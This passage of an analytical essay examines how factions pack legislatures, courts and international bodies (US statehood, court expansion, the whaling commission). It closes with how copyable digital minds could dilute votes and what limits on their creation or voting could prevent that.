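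McCarty and colleagues compared the votes in Congress of Republicans from the new western states with those of Republicans from the old states. The two groups voted much alike on tariffs, the taxes on imports that protected American factories. On currency, the westerners gave the party far less support after 1880, and sometimes less than Democrats did. Overall, the new states probably brought the higher tariffs that Republicans wanted, but also looser money, which the party opposed.

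Both parties often misjudged how individual states would vote. Democrats finally admitted Utah, which gave Bryan its three electoral votes in 1896 but sent two Republicans to the Senate. West Virginia and Oklahoma, which Republicans had wanted to admit, mostly elected Democratic senators up to 1920.

The last two states, Alaska and Hawaii, joined in 1959. Politicians had generally expected Alaska to elect Democrats and Hawaii to elect Republicans, which made it easier to admit both. In presidential elections since then, Alaska has voted for a Democrat only once, in 1964, and Hawaii has voted for a Republican only twice, in 1972 and 1984.

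A new state is an unreliable ally partly because its senators answer to voters who made no commitment to the party that admitted it. Jack Lang's nominees in New South Wales deserted him within weeks of taking their seats, but in the American West most of the change came from the electorate, over several years, as people moved in, silver prices fell and the parties changed. Stewart and Weingast describe the benefit to the admitting party as short- and medium-term, which seems right. It lasts a few elections at best, and the state keeps its two senators long after that. The benefit could still be worth having. Colorado, admitted in 1876, gave Hayes three electoral votes that year, and he won the presidency by one.

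### The case for admitting people who already live there

The best defence of admitting a state is that its residents have a prior claim to representation, one that does not depend on which party gains. They already live under federal law, and Congress can tax them and send them to war. A judge added to a court has no comparable claim to the seat.

On this view, a bad motive does not make the admission wrong. The Republicans of 1889 wanted senators, but the 329,000 people of Washington were still entitled to representation. The motive matters more for the territories Congress left out. If a prior claim was enough for Wyoming, Congress should have admitted Utah and New Mexico at the same time. A party that applies the principle only to territories that support it is using the principle as an excuse.

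The need for representation does not always justify creating a new state, since people could often get representation by joining an existing one. It also does not justify any particular number of states. Dakotans would have had votes in Congress if the whole territory had joined the Union as one state, so giving them a second pair of senators needed some further reason.

Territories with very small populations are harder cases for statehood. *Can Democrats win the Senate by adding states?*, a 2019 article reposted by Hot Air, mentions a Democratic senator's suggestion that Guam and American Samoa should have voting representation. In 2010 Guam had about 160,000 people, or 23% of the average House district's 710,000, so it would have come closer to the old standard than Nevada did. Its residents have the same complaint as anyone else who lives under laws made without them, but two senators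 would give each of them far more influence than most Americans have.

### Washington and Puerto Rico

Washington, D.C., had about 690,000 people at the 2020 census, more than Wyoming or Vermont. Its residents pay federal taxes and have three electoral votes in presidential elections, but their only representative in Congress is a House delegate who cannot vote on the passage of bills. They vote Democratic by about nine to one, so both parties expect statehood to add two Democrats to the Senate.

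The usual plan would shrink the federal district to the area around the White House, the Capitol and other government buildings, and make the rest a state. The ACLU's *Constitutionality of Washington, D.C. Admission Act* (2019) concludes that this would be lawful, but acknowledges at least four serious arguments against it under three parts of the Constitution. One of these parts is the clause that gives Congress authority over a federal district, which opponents read as preventing Congress from reducing the district to a few buildings. In 1846, Congress did make the district smaller by returning the land that came from Virginia. Opponents also argue that Maryland would have to consent, because it gave the remaining land for a capital and not for a new state.

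The most awkward argument against statehood for the District of Columbia concerns the Twenty-third Amendment, which gives the district three electoral votes. If most of the district became a state, the few people living in what remained might control those votes. Congress could try to deal with this by law, but repealing the amendment would be safer, though much harder.

The strongest political objection to statehood for Washington, D.C., is that the city could rejoin Maryland instead. That would give its residents full representation without adding two senators, so defenders of statehood need an argument beyond representation. They can reasonably say that few people in either place want the merger, though Congress has overridden such wishes before. Voters in Indian Territory, now eastern Oklahoma, backed a separate state in 1905, but Congress admitted the territory in 1907 only as part of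 Oklahoma. Congress also tried to combine Arizona and New Mexico but dropped the plan after Arizona's voters rejected it.

Some supporters of statehood openly want the seats. Route Fifty's *The 53-State Solution* (2020) argues that Democrats should add states to counteract the Republicans' advantage in the Senate. *Senate Countermajoritarianism*, which examines how often Senate majorities have represented a minority of the population, finds that this advantage is real in recent decades. But the argument for correcting it would apply just as well to new states made from places that already have representation, and ThinkProgress accordingly suggests splitting California into ten. The residents' own claim to representation would still justify admitting Washington, D.C., if the Senate had no partisan imbalance.

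Puerto Rico is a better test of whether people who argue for statehood on grounds of representation are sincere. In 2020 it had about 3.3 million people, a larger population than twenty of the states. Its residents have been American citizens since 1917, but they can't vote in presidential elections and have only one non-voting member of the House. Its voters are also harder to predict. Jenniffer González-Colón, a Republican who supports statehood, won the governorship in 2024. That uncertainty makes admitting Puerto Rico less useful for partisan advantage, but it doesn't weaken its residents' claim to representation.

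The main difficulty is whether Puerto Ricans want statehood. About 52% voted for it in a yes-or-no referendum in 2020. In 2024, nearly 59% of those who chose an option preferred it to independence or free association, but the ballot did not offer the current territorial status and many voters left the question blank. People with a prior claim to join a body can also decide not to, and a narrow or disputed majority is a weak basis for a decision they probably could not undo.

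The House passed bills to admit Washington, D.C. in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate did not vote on either. A bill usually needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, which makes admission much harder than the Constitution requires. In 2026 Republicans control Congress and the presidency, and neither Washington, D.C. nor Puerto Rico is a state.

### The proposal for 127 states

In January 2020 the *Harvard Law Review* published *Pack the Union*, an unsigned student note that proposed admitting each of Washington's 127 neighbourhoods as a separate state, instead of the whole city as one. Congress would first reduce the federal district to its core buildings. The new states would then help pass four constitutional amendments. The first would transfer the Senate's power to a body that represented citizens equally. The others would make House districts equal in size, elect the president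 by popular vote and change the process for ratifying amendments.

Congress probably has the legal power to admit new states for partisan advantage. Richard Primus, a constitutional scholar, told the Senate in 2021 that Congress could admit ten Washington neighbourhoods as ten states, but that whether it should was a different question (*Written testimony of Professor Richard Primus*). His reasoning would also allow Congress to admit more than ten.

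The note claims that the new states would supply "enough votes in Congress to ratify four amendments". But the states ratify amendments, and an amendment needs three-quarters of them as well as two-thirds of each house. The table assumes that every new state adds one seat to the House's present 435 and all the newcomers vote in favour.

| Stage | Size with 127 new states | Votes needed | Votes from new states | Still needed from others |
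|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 354 | 236 | 254 | None |
| House | 562 | 375 | 127 | 248 of 435 |
| States | 177 | 133 | 127 | 6 of 50 |

The plan would work easily in the Senate, where the new members alone would hold more than two-thirds of the seats. It would probably work among the states as well, but it would be harder in the House. Democrats won 235 seats in the 2018 election, so 127 more would have given them 362, 13 short of two-thirds. A party with a bare majority of 218 would need 216 new members. It could try to make up the difference by dividing the neighbourhoods further, since the Constitution sets no minimum population for a state.

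The note's supporters could cite Nevada as a precedent. Washingtonian's *Harvard Law Review Article Advocates Turning DC's Neighborhoods Into 127 States* (2020) reports that one neighbourhood, Columbia Heights, has more than four times as many people as Nevada had when it joined. That comparison seems to use the 1860 census. With Stewart and Weingast's estimate for 1864, the ratio is closer to one and a half. Most of the new states would be much smaller. The average would have about 5,400 people, roughly a quarter of Nevada's population in 1864.

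The plan would let about 690,000 people in Washington choose 72% of the Senate. Admitting Washington as a single state would be enough to give its residents the representation they lack. The other 126 states would be created to win votes on the amendments, so that part of the plan is packing even if the residents' complaint is completely justified.

The note defends this as a benefit to everyone else. Wyoming and California have the same number of senators, although California has more than sixty times as many people, and small states can block any amendment to change that, so the note proposes to "fight fire with fire". This is a serious argument, and it resembles Asquith's in 1911, when he asked what other lawful way there was to overrule the Lords. But Asquith had first won two elections in which the Lords' veto was a central issue, while the note's plan would not require voters to approve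 the amendments before Congress created the states to pass them.

The method would also work for almost any other purpose. The Universe of Discourse's *A serious proposal to exploit the loophole in the U.S. Constitution* (2020) came after its writer had described the same trick in 2007, admitting many tiny states to ratify amendments, as a way to turn the country into a dictatorship. The note's fourth amendment would close the loophole by requiring the states that ratify future amendments to represent most Americans. The ministers of 1719 had similarly planned to fill the last seats in the Lords before capping its size. The note's plan would leave later majorities much freer than the peerage cap would have, but its supporters would still be using a power they intended to deny to everyone after them.

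## Retaliation and the limits that the cases produced

The Senate committee that rejected Roosevelt's bill in 1937 warned that later governments could use the same method for opposite ends. The table lists the main cases in which a faction added members or threatened to, and what happened afterwards.

| Body | Creating power | Members added or threatened | Outcome | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
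| House of Lords, 1711–12 | The Queen, on Oxford's advice | 12 added | The ministry won its next vote | The Whigs impeached Oxford, and a bill to cap the peerage failed |
| House of Lords, 1832 | The King, on Grey's advice | 50 to 60 threatened | Opponents stayed away and the Reform Bill passed | The Tories kept their seats |
| US Supreme Court, 1866–69 | Congress | 3 seats cut, 2 restored | The Court reversed its ruling on paper money | The Court has had nine seats ever since |
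| US Senate, 1889–90 | Congress and the president | 12 senators from 6 new states | All 12 were Republicans | Republicans had lost Congress and the presidency by 1893 |
| House of Lords, 1911 | The King, on Asquith's advice | Hundreds threatened | The Parliament Act passed | The Lords could delay most bills but not veto them |
| Queensland Legislative Council, 1917–20 | The governor, on ministers' advice | 30 added | The Council voted to abolish itself | A 1934 law required a referendum to bring it back |
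| New South Wales Legislative Council, 1925 | The governor, on Lang's advice | 25 added | The abolition bill failed | Lang's opponents required a referendum for abolition |
| US Supreme Court, 1937 | Congress | Up to 6 proposed | The bill failed | A convention against packing took hold |
| New Zealand Legislative Council, 1950 | The governor-general, on Holland's advice | 29 added | The Council voted to abolish itself | No new chamber replaced it |
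| Canadian Senate, 1990 | The Queen, on Mulroney's advice | 8 added | The sales tax passed | Mulroney's party lost heavily in 1993, but the tax stayed |
| Argentine Supreme Court, 1990 | Congress | 4 added | The court usually backed Menem | A later Congress impeached judges and cut the court to five |
| Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal, 2004 | The National Assembly | 12 added | Chávez gained a majority in every chamber | Chávez held power until he died in 2013 |
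| Turkish Constitutional Court, 2010 | Parliament and the voters | 6 added | The court still sometimes ruled against the government | It stopped reviewing emergency decrees in 2016 |
| Hungarian Constitutional Court, 2011 | Parliament | 4 added | Fidesz's judges became a majority in 2013 | A new government began replacing them in 2026 |

### How the losing side replied

The last column has no clear case of a losing side returning to power and adding its own seats. Losing sides usually responded in other ways. The Whigs prosecuted the minister responsible, Argentina's Congress sought to remove the judges, and Hungary's new government replaced judges without enlarging the court.

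The lack of retaliation in these cases is weaker evidence that packing is safe than it looks. The losers can reply in kind only if they return to power while the body still exists and the law still lets them add to it. Two of the chambers had abolished themselves. In Venezuela and Turkey the governing party stayed in office for many years, and in Canada Mulroney had already filled all the extra seats the law allowed.

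Braver attributes the Democrats' not retaliating after 1869 to President Johnson's isolation from both parties. A simpler reason may be that Democrats did not hold the presidency and both houses of Congress together until 1893. They then passed the law that let Utah become a state. This is perhaps the closest case in the table to retaliation in kind, although Utah had more than enough people to qualify anyway.

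Braver expects a worse result if a party packs the Supreme Court today. Justices serve for life, so a new government could not easily remove the added seats and would have a strong reason to add more. He fears that the Court would keep growing until people stopped accepting rulings they disliked.

### A simulation of repeated packing

*The Endgame of Court-Packing* (Chilton, Epps and colleagues, 2023) estimates how fast the Court would grow, using an agent-based model in which simulated presidents, Congresses and justices follow set rules. Sen, a co-author, described the rules of an early version in *Written Testimony* (2021), submitted to President Biden's commission on the Court.

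In that version, a party adds justices only if it holds both the presidency and the Senate and its presidents have appointed a minority of the Court. When those conditions are met, it acts half the time, adding just enough seats for a one-vote majority. Control of the White House and the Senate changes about as often as it has in the past. Justices live about as long as federal judges usually do, and some choose when to retire so that a friendly president can pick their successor.

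Democratic appointees hold three of the Supreme Court's nine seats. Adding four, as a 2021 bill proposed, would give them a 7 to 6 majority. Republicans could then retake the majority, 8 to 7, by adding two. If no justice died or retired, each later round would also add two seats, and the eighth round would bring the Court to 27.

The simulated Court grows faster than that. In the early version, the typical run had seven further expansions in a century, but the median size was 23 justices after 50 years and 39 after 100. The extra growth probably comes from vacancies. A party that fills several of them builds a lead, and its opponents need more than two seats to overcome it.

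The 2023 version gave similar results. Above the Law (2023), a legal news site, quotes a figure of 37 seats after a century, with 90% of the runs between 23 and 61. The party that starts the packing controls the Court for 55 of the 100 years, with 90% of the runs between 36 and 73. The site compares this with 29 years if nobody packs.

If this is right, fear of retaliation should not deter a party much. A party that packs the Court gains years of control even though its opponents later do the same, and Chilton and colleagues find that the Court would grow only modestly during the likely careers of the politicians who start the process. Repeated packing would also make it less useful for justices to time their retirements. Sen reports that about a quarter of strategic retirements would lose their effect within five years because the other party would enlarge the Court.

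The model leaves out several things that could change these numbers. A law to add justices must also pass the House, which Sen does not list as a condition, and in practice it needs 60 votes in the Senate unless the majority changes the rules. The 50% chance is an assumption that Sen herself calls high, although the team tried other values. These points suggest that the Court would grow more slowly. It would grow faster if a party wanted votes to spare, as Roosevelt did when he insisted on six justices instead of two.

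Sen finds even the larger sizes "not very worrisome", but size is only part of Braver's concern. A Court of fifteen whose majority changed every few elections might lose the public's trust well before it reached 39. Above the Law makes a related point about the 55 years, arguing that Democrats need long, unbroken periods of control to keep regulations in force, while Republicans can gain a good deal from short ones. That claim is partisan, but the same number of years is worth less if the majority keeps changing.

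### Recruiting countries to vote on whaling

There is evidence that both sides added voters to the International Whaling Commission, which regulates whale hunting. Any country can join for a modest fee and gets one vote (Dippel 2015, *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations*). Existing members do not have to approve a newcomer, so no one controls the power to add voters.

Whaling countries founded the International Whaling Commission in the 1940s. Its membership grew from 17 to almost 40 between 1978 and 1982, according to its former secretary, Ray Gambell, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Money, influence and the future of the world's whales*. Most of the newcomers were wealthy countries that did not hunt whales. In 1982 the commission voted to suspend all commercial whaling, by a count usually given as 25 to 7 with five abstentions. Transparency International's *Vote trading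 threatens the integrity of the International Whaling Commission* (2006) gives matching figures of 37 active members, seven of which supported whaling.

The whaling ban needed three-quarters of the votes, as The Christian Science Monitor reports, although Dippel says two-thirds. In a commission of 17, five opponents could have blocked it. Some older members had also turned against whaling, but the ban would probably have failed without the new members.

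Japan then did much the same. Joji Morishita, a spokesman for its delegation, said in 2000 that Japan could end the whaling ban only by persuading opponents or bringing in new countries, and he agreed that persuasion was very difficult. From 1991 to 2006 membership rose from 40 to 70. Countries that received foreign aid mostly joined Japan's side, while richer ones joined its opponents. Landlocked countries joined both sides, with Mongolia and Mali voting with Japan and Switzerland and Luxembourg voting against it. Gambell said he thought both sides were recruiting.

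In June 2006 Japan's side won a majority for the first time. The Independent reported that it passed a declaration condemning the ban on commercial whaling by 33 votes to 32, with China abstaining. But ending the ban required three-quarters of the votes. With 32 countries opposed, Japan needed 96 in favour, so it would have had to find 63 more supporters in a world of fewer than 200 countries.

Critics accused Japan of buying these votes with aid. The Independent reported that Japan had given £2.9 million to St Kitts and Nevis, £5.6 million to Nicaragua and £2.7 million to Palau in the year before the vote, and all three voted with Japan. The aid alone is weak evidence of vote-buying, since Japan was helping about 150 countries, most of which had not joined the commission.

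Dippel's evidence is better because he followed the same countries over time. He measured how aid from Japan and from three opponents of whaling, the United States, Britain and France, changed after a country began to vote with Japan. Japanese aid rose by about $9 per person the next year and by another $9 the year after, then stayed there. Aid from the three opponents fell by about $19 per person.

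Japanese aid rose only after a country had joined Japan's side, so the increase looks like a reward. The cuts by other donors are harder to interpret, because their aid was often already falling. Some countries may have turned to Japan because they were losing money elsewhere. Much of the Japanese result also comes from a few small Caribbean islands, where a modest grant is a large sum per person. Two earlier studies had linked Japanese aid to votes, but Dippel reports that neither result held up when he reran it with stricter methods.

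Neither side gained lasting control. Each had enough votes to stop the other from reaching a three-quarters majority, and contested votes almost ceased in 2007. IWMC, a non-profit group based in Switzerland, puts the membership at 88 on an undated page. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Recruitment was limited in this case because the number of countries is limited, which would not be true of digital minds.

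### Constitutional hardball

Legal scholars often discuss packing as a kind of "constitutional hardball", a term from Tushnet's *Constitutional Hardball* (2004). He uses it for moves that are lawful, if sometimes only barely, but that break with the unwritten assumptions, or "conventions", on which a system of government depends. The stakes also have to be very high, such as control of the whole national government. Asquith's threat to create peers fits this description well, but Mulroney's appointment of eight senators fits it less well because he mainly wanted them to pass a tax.

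Retaliation may depend on whether both sides are equally willing to use hardball tactics. Fishkin and Pozen (2018) argue in *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* that in the United States they are not. In their view, both parties have used such tactics since the mid-1990s, but Republicans have done so more often and more intensely.

Bernstein (2018), in *Constitutional Hardball Yes, Asymmetric Not So Much*, agrees that Republicans have played more hardball but doubts that Democrats have played much less. He objects to counting government shutdowns, one of the main examples, against Republicans alone, because it took both parties to cause them. Fishkin and Pozen (2019), in *Evaluating Constitutional Hardball*, answer that two sides can take part in a fight without behaving alike. That is true, but it does not settle who was more aggressive. Any count depends on which acts a scholar includes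 and how serious each was.

The early version of the simulation assumed that both parties were equally likely to pack the Court when they could. If Republicans are more willing to pack it, Democrats would probably get fewer than 55 years of control by packing first.

Fishkin and Pozen noted in 2018 that Democrats had become more aggressive in response to President Trump, but expected the old imbalance to return. Support for a larger Court has since grown among Democrats. The UnPopulist's *The Unfortunate Necessity of Court Packing to Stop America’s Authoritarian Drift*, an opinion article that favours enlarging the Court, calls expansion the party's emerging mainstream position. But Democrats did not enlarge the Court when they held the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2021 and 2022.

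### Waiting for an election

People in these cases proposed several ways to limit packing. In 1910, Edward VII required ministers to win an election on the question first. A stricter version of his condition would also require a government to try its other lawful options before packing.

Of the leaders in the table, Asquith came closest to meeting this test. Grey had won one election on reform. Holland had promised abolition before he won, but the New Zealand Council was not blocking his programme, so creating members was hardly a last resort. Oxford, Roosevelt and Mulroney did not ask the voters beforehand. Queensland's government had asked its voters in 1917 and lost.

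In 1910 the King could insist on an election because he could refuse to create peers until ministers held one. By 1990 the Crown in Canada followed the prime minister's advice, so nobody could insist on an election there.

Waiting for the next election also fails in an emergency that threatens elections themselves. Siegel (2022), in *The Trouble with Court-Packing*, opposes packing the Supreme Court except in three extreme circumstances. He discusses the argument that if Republicans were ending American democracy, Democrats could no longer change the Court by winning elections. People who believed this could not reasonably agree to wait. But a government that wants to pack a court can always say that democracy is in danger, so this exception needs someone else to judge whether the danger is real.

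### A cap

Canada's cap on extra senators let Mulroney add eight and no more. Eight votes were still enough for him to pack the Senate because the two sides were so close. A cap prevents packing only when it is smaller than the gap between the sides, and whoever writes it can't know what that gap will be.

Most of the other proposed caps, including the 1719 cap on the Lords and the 1954 amendment on the Supreme Court, never took effect. Congress limited the Court to seven seats in 1866, but only by an ordinary law, and it raised the number three years later under a friendlier president. A cap that is harder to repeal can entrench a majority. Canada's compromise reduced that danger by allowing a few temporary seats.

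### Consent from someone who does not gain

In several cases, a faction could add members only with the permission of someone who would not benefit from their votes. Lord Kimberley refused to give Mackenzie six more Canadian senators, and Goold-Adams refused to appoint more members in Queensland. Each refusal blocked the new appointments for as long as the person who made it stayed in office.

Factions then found ways to choose who gave consent. William Lennon, who had been a Labor politician until recently, appointed the last fourteen members for Queensland's government. Fidesz changed the membership of the committee that nominated Hungary's judges. West Virginia's founders gave Virginia's consent themselves. Requiring consent therefore limits a faction only if it cannot appoint or replace the people who must agree.

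Whoever decides whether to admit new members should also have little to lose from admitting them. The peers of 1911 would not have gained from hundreds of new colleagues, but they were poor judges of whether to admit them because each new peer would have diluted their votes.

Pozen (2019) suggests a more general solution, which he calls "anti-hardball". A party hands the disputed power to a neutral body instead of copying its opponent's tactic. Most countries have done this with the drawing of electoral districts, but no government in the table did it with the power to add members. Britain's appointments commission is the closest existing body, but it cannot limit how many peers a prime minister creates.

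### A prior claim

A rule could also restrict new seats to people with a prior claim to one, which suits new states much better than courts. Congress had something like this rule in its custom of expecting a territory to reach a certain population before becoming a state, but the custom broke down when one party had enough votes to ignore it, as happened with Nevada. Looking at prior claims has helped people judge such decisions more than it has prevented them.

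In the International Whaling Commission, it can be hard to say which countries have a claim to membership. Landlocked countries such as Switzerland and Mongolia catch no whales, but they can argue that they have as much interest in them as anyone else because whales swim in waters that belong to nobody. If every country has a claim on these grounds, requiring one cannot limit the recruitment of new members.

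### Changing the voting rule

The Parliament Act of 1911 has the best record of the alternatives to packing. Its limit on the Lords' veto has lasted for more than a century and has left governments little reason to create hundreds of peers. Roosevelt considered a similar rule for the Supreme Court but never proposed it.

Rules that make packing unnecessary are difficult to pass because the people who would lose power usually have to agree to them. The Lords gave up their veto in 1911 only because Asquith was threatening to create enough new peers to outvote them. Once the veto was gone, governments no longer needed to pack the House to pass their bills.

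A new voting rule can also help a faction pack a deciding body, as Venezuela's did in 2004 by letting a simple majority of the Assembly eventually appoint judges. Raising a threshold is less likely to help packing. The three-quarters rule protected the whaling ban, but it would have protected unlimited whaling just as well if the ban's supporters had not reached three-quarters first.

Sen would rather change how long justices serve. Most plans for 18-year terms on a fixed schedule would give each president two appointments per four-year term, so a party would have less reason to add seats. In her 2021 survey, 51% of Americans supported such terms and 18% opposed them, while 32% supported a larger Court and 42% opposed it. Term limits alone would not stop a future majority from adding justices, though.

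### Why factions held back

Practical obstacles explain much of the restraint. Delay in the US Congress was a major reason Roosevelt's bill to add justices failed, whereas Menem got his through Argentina's Congress within a year of taking office.

The House of Lords fits this explanation less well. A minister and a willing monarch could create peers in days, but in the two centuries after Oxford governments made only two serious threats to create enough of them to win a vote. Ministers often had other ways to win votes there, and in 1832 and 1911 the monarch was reluctant to create the peers.

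There is less evidence that fear of retaliation held anyone back. Most of the people who warned of it, such as the senators who opposed Roosevelt, were trying to stop someone else from packing. The nearest exception is Lord Midleton, who told his own party in 1911 that it could not condemn the creation of peers and then copy it. But the table omits politicians who privately feared retaliation and so never proposed packing, which means fear may have mattered more than the table shows.

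Grey and Roosevelt both had principled misgivings about packing, but each sought the power to do it. Voters also seem to judge packing partly by who gains. In an April 2021 Reuters/Ipsos poll that Sen cites, 57% of Democrats but only 26% of Republicans wanted thirteen justices, when a Democratic president would have chosen the new ones. Principled objections seem to have had the most effect when they came from people whose agreement the faction needed, such as Edward VII in 1910 and the Democratic senators who voted against Roosevelt's bill.

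## How many votes copied digital minds should have

The politicians in the earlier cases packed chambers and courts with people who were already alive. Someone who could make digital minds could create new voters. For now, this is a question about possible future minds. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI system could be a person even if it felt nothing, as long as it had a sense of justice and could form and pursue its own idea of a good life. They do not think any current system meets that standard.

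For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, mostly researchers and forecasters who work on digital minds, AI, philosophy or related subjects. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median estimate was a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle. For the chance that someone will have created one, the median was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

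Respondents also expected fast growth. Caviola and Saad asked them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. On that assumption, the median respondent thought that within five years digital minds could collectively have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. This suggests a very large population, though it is not a headcount. The median respondent also expected that ten years after the first digital mind, half of citizens would support basic protection from harm for such minds, but only 30% would support civil rights.

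Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who think digital minds are likely or important, so the dates are weak evidence of when such minds might arrive. The expected growth matters more for voting, because even if digital minds arrive late, there could be little time to change election law.

### The right to copy and the right to vote

The legal scholar Ryan Calo described a "Copy or Vote Paradox" in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015). He imagined a machine that claims to be self-aware, which no one can disprove. The machine has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, in which the US Supreme Court called procreation a basic civil right, and it argues that it can reproduce only by copying itself. Its copies then ask to count towards representation in Congress, and eventually to vote. A machine with the right to copy itself and the right to vote could outvote everyone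 else, so Calo asks which right the law should take away.

In 2015 Calo saw little reason to expect human-like AI in the foreseeable future. He used the example to show how badly existing law would fit conscious machines. In 2017 he asked The Boston Globe to imagine an AI that could make 10 million versions of itself every second, and asked whether all of them should get a vote.

The copies could affect elections even without voting. States receive seats in the House of Representatives according to their total population, including children and other residents who cannot vote. If copies counted as residents, a state with many data centres would gain seats, and its human voters would choose who filled them. To prevent this, a law that denied copies the vote would also have to leave them out of the census.

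Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that a dozen American states have considered bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood. Permanently denying it would stop anyone from packing an electorate with copies, but it would also exclude a digital mind that had never copied itself and had as good a claim to vote as any human.

### Counting minds that split and merge

Calo's example treats each copy as one more voter. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that anyone could count artificial persons so easily, since one might split into many identical duplicates, merge them back together, or restore itself from a saved version. "One person, one vote" works for humans because each of us has one body and remains a single individual. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no clear answer to how many persons a system that splits and merges contains, or how many votes it should have.

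Suppose a mind splits into 1,000 copies on Monday, the copies vote on Tuesday, and they merge on Wednesday. Counting the copies running on election day gives 1,000 voters, although there was one mind before the election and one after it. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents raised similar problems, including that of dormant copies that run only now and then.

A minimum period of existence before voting would stop a faction from winning a vote with copies made two days earlier. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give this rule some support. They think of a person as someone who exercises a sense of justice and pursues a way of life over time, so they doubt that an AI instance lasting only a few minutes could qualify. But a faction could get round the rule by making its copies early and keeping them running.

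### Packing and other ways to change who counts

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) considers AI systems designed to follow the combined values of society. People can try to make such a system act differently by changing those combined values. Baum sorts these manipulations by whether they change who counts, how the system measures people's values, or how it combines them. He also separates changes to the design from actions people take once the system is in use.

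| What changes | In the design | Once the system is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| How the system measures values | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to assimilate |
| How it combines values | Gerrymander | No example |

Creating voters belongs in the same category as killing rivals, because both change who counts without changing the rules. Baum mentions governments that have encouraged births in one group or sterilised members of another. If AI systems counted too, he writes, mass-producing them "could be as simple as copying and pasting AI software onto new hardware". A rule that counts every mind equally may be fair when written but still give a faction a reason to make more minds.

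Baum also points out that a single attack might change the values of every copy of a mass-produced mind. A faction might then win by altering millions of minds that someone else had made for ordinary work, without making any voters itself. He suggests that if artificial minds are vulnerable enough to such attacks, that may be a reason not to count them.

One of his tests for a manipulation is whether it gives a better account of who should count. The campaign for women's suffrage passes because women already existed and the law wrongly excluded them. A faction that makes 80 million minds to win a vote is not correcting such an exclusion, because the minds did not exist until the faction made them. Once they exist, though, excluding them may itself be wrong.

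### An electorate of 100 million

Suppose a country of 100 million voters holds a vote on succession (handing the future to AI), with 40 million in favour and 60 million against. The arithmetic for how many new voters would reverse the result is the same as for a court or an upper chamber.

| Share required | Opponents to persuade | New supporters to create | Result after creating them |
|---|---|---|---|
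| Simple majority | Just over 10 million | Just over 20 million | Just over 60 million to 60 million |
| Two-thirds | About 26.7 million | 80 million | 120 million to 60 million |
| Three-quarters | 35 million | 140 million | 180 million to 60 million |

At Calo's rate of 10 million copies a second, a supporter could win the simple majority in just over two seconds and the three-quarters vote in 14 seconds. That rate is far-fetched, because every copy needs hardware to run on, but at a million copies a day the three-quarters vote would take only 140 days. A higher threshold protected the whaling ban because the world has fewer than 200 countries, but with digital minds it might only give opponents a few more months.

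### Limiting how many minds people may create

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask what would happen if people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect that societies would soon limit births, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs or to obtain a permit under a quota. They argue that if such rules would be acceptable for humans, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds.

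A bond would protect a welfare system better than it would protect an election. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to be much cheaper to support than humans, so the bond might be small. At $1,000 per mind, the bond for 20 million minds would be $20 billion, which a large company or a government could afford.

A quota would work better if it were tight. If the country allowed a million new minds a year and supporters of succession got every permit, they would need 21 years to win a simple majority and 140 years to reach three-quarters.

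The result also depends on who uses the permits, because an equal right to create voters favours the side more willing to use it. If all 100 million voters received one permit each and used it to create a like-minded voter, succession would still lose, by 80 million to 120 million. But if only its supporters used their permits, they would win by 80 million to 60 million.

Enforcement would be intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to govern what happens on any hardware that could run digital minds, including private computers. To protect privacy, they suggest using a digital mind as the inspector and having it delete its memories after reporting whether it found a crime. Creators could also move abroad, and some of Caviola and Saad's respondents mentioned production at sea or in space. A country could not easily stop that, but it could refuse to register the new minds as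 voters.

### Sharing one vote among copies

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the duplicates. Under this rule, called vote sharing here, a creator and all its copies divide one vote. If one supporter of succession made 80 million copies, the group would still have one vote and the result would stay at 40 million to 60 million. Supporters could even lose votes by copying themselves if some of the copies changed their minds.

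Vote sharing also avoids much of the counting problem. When a mind splits, the parts share its vote, and if they merge again, their shares recombine. Officials need to know how many votes the system started with, but not how many persons it contains on election day. Mergers between unrelated minds are harder to handle. If the merged mind kept both votes, a rich mind could collect votes by paying others to merge with it, but if it kept only one, minds would have a political reason not to merge.

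If only exact duplicates had to share a vote, a faction could slightly alter each copy, such as by changing its taste in music, and claim a full vote for it. But if every descendant of an original had to share, two minds that had lived apart for fifty years would still have half a vote each. Identical twins have the same genes, but they don't have to share a vote, because they live separate lives.

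Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies may have collective rights and responsibilities, because two copies can resemble each other more than a person resembles their much younger self. This supports sharing a vote soon after a split, but the argument weakens as the copies become less alike. The law could therefore give each copy a full vote after a waiting period, perhaps the 18 years that most human children wait.

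The waiting period would have to be measured in calendar time. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human ones. At 1,000 times human speed, a mind would experience 18 years in less than a week, so a faction could raise an adult electorate between the announcement of a vote and polling day. But 18 calendar years would feel like 18,000 to that mind. No single period would seem reasonable to both humans and fast digital minds, although a long one would give other voters time to respond.

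The rule has a bigger gap for newly generated minds, because they have no original to share a vote with. A company could train one model and use it to produce 20 million minds with different memories and personalities. If the law treated them as copies of the model, they would share one vote even if they had little in common. If it treated them as unrelated, succession would be within one vote of winning.

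The law could make digital minds share their creator's vote, but a company has no vote to share. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected companies to lead the production of digital minds in the first decade. If they are right, most early digital minds would start without a vote and would need another way to earn one. To prevent packing, earning a vote would have to take about as long as raising a human child, and the creator should be about as unsure as a parent of how the new voter will turn out.

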